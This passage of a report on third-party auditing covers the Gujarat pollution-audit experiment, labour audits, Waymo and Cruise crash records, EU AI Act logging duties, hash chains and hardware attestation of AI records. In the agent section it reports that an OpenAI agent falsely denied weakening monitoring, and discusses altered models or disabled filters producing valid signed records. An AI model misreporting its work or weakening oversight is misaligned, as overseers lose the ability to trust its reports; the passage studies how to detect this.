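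The new method stops developers from picking a convenient baseline, which was probably the worst fault of the old ones, but it still relies on a forecast from past deforestation. If a new government starts enforcing its forest laws and clearing falls across the province, every project there will receive credits for the government's work until Verra updates the baseline. Comparing each project with matched forest afterwards would avoid this, and Verra already does something similar in a method for managed forests. But developers then can't tell investors in advance how many credits to expect, which makes it harder to raise the money to protect the forest.

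## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

Forest carbon developers hire and pay the verifiers who check their credits, and a company that wants a SOC 2 report hires and pays its audit firm. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. It is usually hard to tell how much this distorts audit reports, because nobody knows what an honest auditor would have found. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues checked pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending a second team to remeasure pollution at the same factories.

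### The audits that plants bought

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and sent their readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

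The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and a plant that filed no report could have its water and electricity cut off.

But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Some auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator ignored the reports, and lost.

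### Four changes at 233 plants

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these private audits. A lottery assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old system as a control group.

First, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plant had to accept that auditor. Second, the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.

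Third, staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The researchers call these visits backchecks. The colleges held a different class of certificate and could not audit these plants, so they had no clients to please among the plants.

The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

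Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants. Nobody had told the auditors there to expect this, and the results affected neither the auditors' pay nor the regulator's treatment of the plants. The backchecks showed how accurate audits were under the old rules.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulates, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit. This bunching looks suspicious, but accurate readings could also produce it. Plants could save money on pollution control by aiming just below the limit, or a regulator under industry influence might have set the limit slightly above what most plants already emitted.

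If either explanation were right, the backcheck readings would have bunched in the same place, but only 19% of them fell there. In the backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit, compared with 7% in the audits. The backchecks also included more very low readings than the audits, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a passing number without measuring anything, even at clean plants.

The table compares the two sets of readings in both groups. Its second row combines eight air and water pollutants and comes from the study's regression estimates.

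| Share of readings | Old rules: auditors | Old rules: backchecks | New rules: auditors | New rules: backchecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the old rules, about 29% of all readings were false reports of compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, an audit reading within the limit was correct about 66% of the time under the old rules and 92% under the new ones. Simply assuming that every reading was within the limit would have been correct 56% of the time under the old rules, so the audits gave the regulator very little information.

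Plants under both the old and new rules knew their audit dates in advance, so they could have run their filters properly on those days and switched them off before the backcheck. But the gap between audits and backchecks was much smaller under the new rules, so this behavior doesn't seem to account for the larger gap under the old ones. It also wouldn't explain why so many readings ended up just below the limit.

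In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms were more likely to report pollution above the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result.

The reform made audit reports more honest, but problems remained. Auditors under the new rules still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit. Each year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit, and the new rules made no significant difference to that share. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that filed no audit.

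### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Among plants that were not also part of a separate experiment with extra inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports an overall fall of 28%.

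However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them probably remained over the limit. The regulator's penalties may explain this pattern. Its files show that when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit therefore carried a much greater risk of these penalties for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

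The size of the average effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effect dropped from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad. That seems reasonable, but 0.21 is probably best read as the upper end of a range.

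### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, each too small to measure anything well.

The evidence on two of the parts is weaker. Pollution readings from treatment plants had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, just as accuracy pay began. Readings from the control group did not jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, although something else might have changed at treatment plants at the same time. Some auditors also became more accurate at control plants after the first surprise backchecks there, presumably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

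Duflo and colleagues argue that several of the changes would have done little alone. Without checks, auditors could simply pocket higher pay. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some checks. An auditor assigned at random for 15,000 rupees couldn't afford to take the samples. The argument is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it.

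Italian mayors appointed the auditors of their own towns' accounts until 2011, when the country began switching to random assignment. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns using the reform's staggered rollout. Towns under the new system ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more in taxes. This wasn't a randomized trial, and healthier budgets don't show that the audits were more accurate. Still, the results suggest that taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party can help even without a bonus for accuracy.

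There was some demand in Gujarat for auditors with a reputation for honesty, but far too little to make the whole market reliable without such reforms. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same four economists found that some auditors performed well under the old system. These auditors seemed to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties.

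Gujarat's regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which helped pay for the trial. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. But they leave the audit fee to later guidelines, and one clause lets a company assign an audit of its own project, which seems to let companies choose a friendly auditor again.

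### Labour audits in 66 countries

Clothing brands and other buyers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a respected labour standard weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

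*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. All came from one large auditing company, and about 70% took place in China. Audits reported an average of 6.5 violations. Every factory in the data had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory by different teams, adjusting for year, team size and other differences.

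| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | About 2% more |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Neither a postgraduate degree nor arriving unannounced made a clear difference. The difference between mixed and all-female teams could be due to chance.

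The study is observational, so some of these differences may have other causes. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that, for example, better-trained auditors systematically went to worse factories. Short and colleagues found no sign of such a bias in several checks, but they accept that they can't rule it out and call for randomized experiments.

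A second limitation is that nobody went back to the factories to recount the violations, and an experiment on team composition alone wouldn't fix this. A team that reports seven violations may have been more thorough than one that reports six, or just stricter about borderline cases. Given what the auditors were looking for, thoroughness seems the more likely explanation for the effect of training. The effect of gender is harder to explain. Short and colleagues suggest that female workers, who are probably the majority in these industries, talk more openly to female auditors, but also that female auditors may apply rules more strictly.

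The 8% difference for payment is also much smaller than the effect in Gujarat. One reason may be that the Gujarat plants both chose and paid their auditors, while a supplier who pays doesn't necessarily get to choose the auditor. Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. The figure also excludes any supplier who went to a more lenient auditing company, because all the audits came from one company.

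### Few clients, scarce experts and no agreed measurement

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, but they caution that their results may not carry over to other industries. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and a standard way to measure smoke. Frontier AI has a handful of companies, few people able to audit them, and often no agreement on what to measure.

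Random checks on a sample are much less effective when auditors have few clients. If an auditor files 100 pollution readings and 29 are false, a regulator who repeats a random 20 has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing every false one. But an auditor who issues a single opinion each year has an 80% chance of avoiding a one-in-five check. A regulator with only six companies to oversee could instead repeat the important measurements at all of them.

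Assigning auditors is also less of a protection when there are few clients, because an auditor assigned to a company this year may hope to sell it advice or work there next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a waiting period before auditors can take such jobs, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose AI auditors or a central fund pay them. Reputation might work better where there are few auditors and everyone knows them, but Duflo and colleagues note that American experience with very concentrated audit markets is not encouraging.

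When experts are scarce, it is harder to find auditors who are both independent and competent. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, and engineering colleges supplied separate people to check their work. In a field with few experts, random assignment could give a difficult system to an auditor who doesn't understand it. Vannutelli found that the Italian reform worked better where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that auditors need expertise as well as independence. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) says that public appointment of private AI auditors should reduce conflicts of interest, but that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of audits.

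Auditors also need time to learn a complicated client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year in such cases. The labour audits are evidence against longer assignments, since returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations. But that loss is small, and an auditor who needs six months to understand a company's systems may be worth keeping for three years.

The lack of an agreed measurement is the hardest of these problems. A backcheck can expose a false reading only because two honest people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could check the chatbot company's poison filter by sending the first team's requests to the same version of the chatbot and comparing how many got through. The team couldn't check this way whether the company's safeguards are "adequate", because two honest experts might disagree, as the ESG rating agencies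 do about the same company. Paying auditors to match the second opinion would reward them for guessing what the other expert thinks. A regulator that wants to copy Gujarat therefore has to decide which quantities auditors will measure, and how, before it can pay them for accuracy.

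## Driverless-car crash records at Waymo and Cruise

For driverless cars, American regulators have at least chosen an outcome to count. People can usually agree on whether a crash injured someone, and since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required companies that run automated cars to report such crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, bases its main safety claim on its reports. In October 2023, Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, filed a report that left out the worst part of a crash, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

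### How Waymo arrives at 82%

According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo calculated the 82% figure itself, using crash counts and mileage for its own cars and for human drivers in the same cities.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files with NHTSA and its mileage from its own logs. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was reportedly hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles as involved either. It publishes the report number of each crash, so a critic can look the crash up in NHTSA's public file and dispute the classification.

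Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and official traffic estimates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since people tend to crash more often in dense areas. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68.

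| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Corrected for unreported human crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | Yes |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | No |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | No |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 if they had crashed at the human rate. Chance can't explain a gap that large, so any serious doubt has to be about how Waymo produced these figures.

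Correcting for unreported crashes makes fairly little difference. Without the correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% advantage. The 95% figure for serious injuries is less certain because it is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% to 90%.

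Waymo has a good reason to focus on injuries and airbag deployments instead of all crashes. For years NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Few people would report such a collision to the police. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, as Waymo's data release notes record (Waymo, 2025).

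### An outside recount

Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 7.14 million miles up to October 2023 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. A follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than for human drivers, and no type of crash was significantly more common.

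The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, recounted the crashes, which peer reviewers don't normally do when they check whether a method makes sense. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with all 1,692 records that companies had sent NHTSA about their most automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then dropped those that happened on private property, weren't crashes or involved a human at the wheel. That left 736 with a usable description.

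They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, assuming the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

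This is very close to Waymo's 82%, even though Waymo adds an estimate of human drivers' crashes that were not reported to police, while Teoh and colleagues remove Waymo crashes that people would not normally report. The agreement is good evidence that neither adjustment alone produces the result.

Some of the recount's results are based on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, which is far too few to tell whether cyclists are safer around these cars.

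Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo responds that its airbags open even when no one is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag opened are down by as much as injury crashes. This is mostly convincing. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers, but only "on a limited scale".

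### What insurers recorded

Waymo wrote the crash reports that both calculations use. Insurance claims are much closer to independent outcome data, because they come from people who want money from Waymo and are recorded by the insurer. A driver with a sore neck may not call the police but has a reason to file a claim.

Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo reports that the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The 92% figure is based on two injury claims against Waymo, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

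Waymo's cars are newer than many of the cars people drive, so the second study also compared them with only human-driven cars from recent model years. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Better brakes and built-in driver aids can therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

Swiss Re isn't fully independent of Waymo, since three of the six people who wrote the first study also wrote the 7.14-million-mile paper with Kusano. Liability claims also differ slightly from crashes, because someone has to blame the car, and some claims are filed years later. But Waymo can't stop an injured stranger from filing a claim, and the claims support the same conclusion as the crash reports.

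### Miles, places and deaths

All of these studies use Waymo's own mileage figures. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, and in most states nobody else counts it. Overstating it would lower every reported crash rate. But the 82% advantage would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million. The company now gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). At five miles each, those rides would add up to 48 million miles in less than five months.

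The mix of crashes also suggests that overstated mileage alone doesn't explain Waymo's lower crash rates. Overstated mileage would make every type of crash appear to fall by the same percentage, but intersection crashes with injuries are down 96% and rear-end crashes 48%. Intersection crashes make up about 39% of the human benchmark but 8% of Waymo's injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA, and its results agree with Waymo's on this point. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show how often the cars crash, only how their crashes differ from those of human drivers.

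The choice of benchmark matters more than the mileage. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 6.71. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27, which the correction for unreported crashes would raise to about 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around the city, while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy districts where its taxis work. Waymo's choice is reasonable, since a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But against a human rate of 1.87, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 64% lower instead of 90% lower.

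Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Beating that average supports the claim that replacing typical drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober taxi driver who is paying attention, and Waymo says nobody has public data good enough for that comparison. Waymo also hasn't adjusted for the time of day, which may well make its cars look less safe by comparison. About 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars may do more of their driving at night.

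Fatal crashes are still too rare to support much of a conclusion. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would produce about six. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo says it doesn't publish fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes through the end of 2024.

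The 82% is also an average over every version of the software since the service began. If an update made the cars somewhat worse at turning left, the change would be hard to see in that average for months, because it includes tens of millions of miles with few crashes from earlier versions.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a viral clip of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic.

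The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It had already restricted them after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrective steps had not stopped the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered these rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

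Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to its crash figures. Even a crash might not have changed the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

Suppose one in every 200 drives into a construction zone ends with an injured worker. A fleet could make 50 such drives and still have a 78% chance of injuring no one. A regulator who relied on crash figures would probably learn about the fault only after many more close calls, or after someone got hurt. The DMV acted on the close calls instead, which seems right when the same fault keeps coming back after a repair.

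The ban is consistent with Waymo's statistics, because a car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still mishandle a line of traffic cones on a freeway. But a passenger would have been wrong to assume that "82% fewer injury crashes" applied to the whole service, including a ride down Route 101.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise had also advertised that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further.

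By the next day Cruise had the car's video, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a review Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise staff met officials from several agencies that day and sent NHTSA the required crash report, which described the collision but left out the dragging. Staff meant to play the video in the meetings and let officials draw their own conclusions. Connection problems seem to have interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

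The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days.

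The fines came later and were small. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, collected $112,500 from Cruise, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines did. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and a year later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending about $10 billion on the company.

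Quinn Emanuel's review, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to mislead anyone. The review, which Cruise paid for, was noticeably less critical of the company than the statement Cruise signed ten months later in its settlement with prosecutors, although a company may have reasons to admit something in a settlement other than its being true.

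### Why outsiders could check these records

Cruise's internal record was accurate, since the video showed everything. People at the company introduced the falsehood when they turned the video into a written account, so investigators who suspected Cruise only needed to obtain the video. In the poison filter case, the log was missing 800 requests, and even an honest summary of it would have left them out.

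They could do so because the law required Cruise to report the crash. Cruise had also given journalists a version of the video that ended before the dragging, but nobody fined it for that. The federal penalties were for what it told NHTSA. When a company has a duty to report, it can be penalized for leaving something out, and officials have a document to compare with other evidence. But the duty covers only the events that the rules define, which excludes a car driving past traffic cones without hitting anything, because that isn't a crash.

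Other people also knew parts of what had happened. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, a hospital had treated her injuries, and more than one agency was asking questions. When Waymo's cars injure someone, the police, the other driver and an insurer may all have records, so a company that hid many such crashes would run a high risk of exposure. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, there are usually no such outside records, which makes incident reports from AI developers harder to check.

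Crash counts alone would have revealed little about Cruise, because the crash of 2 October counts as one injury crash with or without the dragging. The totals could also misleadingly make Cruise look safer than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged that 41 crashes involving driverless Cruise cars and 64 involving driverless Waymo cars were worth reporting to the police, but they couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise because it had not published enough mileage.

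Some of the missing mileage was available from California, where companies report driverless miles to the Public Utilities Commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used those reports to compare the two companies in San Francisco and found that Cruise crashed more often per mile. The samples were small, about one million miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage from every company by month and location, so that researchers can calculate crash rates without relying on companies to volunteer the figures.

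## What the logs of AI systems can prove

A mistake by an AI system that ranks job applicants or answers questions about poisons may leave no trace except in a log that the system itself writes. The European Union will soon require logs for some AI systems, and researchers have proposed ways to detect later edits and to tie records to trusted hardware. These methods can show that nobody has changed a record, or that it came from a particular program, but a record that passes both checks can still be false.

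### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's examples are AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally classed as high-risk, so the company with the poison filter would probably have no duty to log unless it sold the chatbot for one of these uses.

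*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system. They must also cover events that help the provider (its developer) and the deployer (its user) monitor it. The article mostly doesn't specify which events these are.

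It is specific only about remote biometric identification, such as a police system that compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people. That log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor could use it to count false matches. But the minimum doesn't include the face of a wanted person the system failed to recognise, so it has the same gap as the poison filter's log. The gap has a good reason, because closing it would mean storing the faces of everyone who walked past. The police could instead estimate the misses by sending volunteers past the camera.

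*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs are not enough to comply with Article 12. These logs record inputs, outputs, times, model versions and errors, but many serious failures occur in how people interact with the system. For example, a hiring tool's log may show a correct score for every applicant but not that the recruiter rejected everyone who scored below 60 without reading their applications. The warning is sensible, but the legal argument is less certain. Article 12 mentions the people who check results only in its rules for biometric systems, which suggests that lawmakers did not make recording human interaction a minimum requirement for every system.

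Whoever controls the logs must keep them. activemind.legal's *Article 19* sets out this rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it out for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on personal data, provides otherwise. If an employer uses a hiring tool that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold most of the log. An applicant who complains after eight months could find that the log has been deleted, although a regulator might reasonably say that six months was too short for a hiring tool.

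None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) also lists August 2030 for certain systems intended for public authorities and the end of 2030 for parts of the EU's large IT systems.

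Article 12 requires a system to be able to write a log, but it doesn't mention protecting the log from later edits.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash. A hash chain uses such a function to tie each log entry to all the earlier ones:

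h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here H is the hash function, record(i) is the content of entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value.

SHA-256 is too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 100. The poison filter writes each record as a two-digit danger score followed by a 1 if it blocked the answer or a 0 if the user received it. The first record, 911, means a score of 91 and a block. Its hash is 623, the remainder when 37 × 100 + 911 = 4,611 is divided by 997.

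| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 911 | 623 | 911 | 623 |
| 2 | 870 | 990 | 871 | 991 |
| 3 | 951 | 692 | 951 | 729 |

That evening the company sends the latest hash, 692, to an outside auditor. A month later an employee changes the second record from 870 to 871, which makes an answer the user received look as if it had been blocked. When the auditor recalculates the chain from the edited log, the last hash is 729 instead of 692. The auditor knows that someone has changed the log, but not where. If the company had sent all three hashes, the first mismatch would have been at the second record.

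A copy of the hash has to be kept outside the company. If the company had kept the only copy, the employee could have replaced the stored hashes with 991 and 729, and the log would have looked consistent. The auditor doesn't need to see any users' messages until the check takes place. The employee can still edit a new entry without detection until the company sends the next hash, which could be up to a day if it sends one hash a day.

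The toy function is much too weak for real use, because the employee could get back to 692 by also lowering the third record by 37, from 951 to 914. SHA-256 is designed to make such compensating changes impractical to find.

### Missing and false entries

Suppose that between the second and third entries, another user asked for help with a poison, and the filter gave the request a score of 40, below its threshold, and wrote no entry. The three hashes are still 623, 990 and 692, and the auditor's check succeeds. The check can detect that someone deleted an entry after the company lodged the hash, but not that the filter never wrote one. For June, the company could produce a perfect chain of 1,500 entries with no record of the 800 missed requests.

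An auditor needs a second source to find messages missing from the filter's log, just as SOC 2 auditors can use payroll to find departed employees missing from a company's list of leavers. Numbering the log entries wouldn't help, because the filter would number only the entries it wrote. The chatbot's billing system might count every message, and its count could then expose an hour when the filter was down, but it couldn't identify the messages about poisons.

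Checking a chain also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. The filter might write "blocked" when it sends the command to stop an answer, without confirming that the answer stopped. Even if the user got the answer, the second record would be 871 from the beginning, the company would lodge 729, and every later check would match. Someone could find the error by comparing the record with the user's own copy of the conversation.

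A matching hash chain is strong evidence that nobody has edited the log since the company lodged the hash. It provides almost no evidence that the filter stops poison requests (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a company can chain a bad filter's log as easily as a good one's.

### When an agent keeps its own records

False entries are a particular concern with AI agents, which can carry out long tasks and report on their own work. OpenAI has reported that one of its agents falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring.

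Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers signed and chained records of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. A valid signature shows that the software held the right key. But Sokolov points out that the records come from the same software they are meant to check. If someone secretly replaced the model or switched off a safety filter, the altered software could still produce well-formed, correctly signed records.

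Sokolov compares these records to a logbook an aircraft's crew writes, and proposes adding something more like a flight recorder. When a computer starts, a security chip accumulates hashes of the software the computer loads, and the system can add a hash of the AI model. When the agent records an action, the chip signs these values together with a hash of the outcome and a fresh random number from the person checking. That person can then see whether the computer had loaded the approved model and whether the signature belongs to this outcome or an earlier one.

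In a small experiment, Sokolov's checker accepted a genuine record and flagged a changed model hash, an old signature and a forged outcome. The experiment used a software imitation of the chip and a placeholder for the model hash, so it shows that the procedure can work, but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

The flight recorder comparison also slightly overstates what the chip can prove. A flight recorder stores measurements of the flight itself, whereas the chip measures which software the computer loaded. Suppose an approved agent on an approved computer refunds a customer $500 but records $50. The chip would correctly certify the model and the hash of the false record, so a bank statement would be better evidence of the refund.

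### Running a safety test inside trusted hardware

Hardware can also certify the result of a test, which an auditor designs and which therefore doesn't depend on what the company chose to log. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines hardware attestation as cryptographically signed evidence from hardware about its identity, configuration and operating state. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to prove that a particular model got a particular result, while the company keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps the test secret. Their procedure works like this:

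1. An isolated part of a computer, called an enclave, starts from published software. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it.
2. The enclave creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing that key and hashes of the enclave's software, which the company and the auditor compare with the published version.
3. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.
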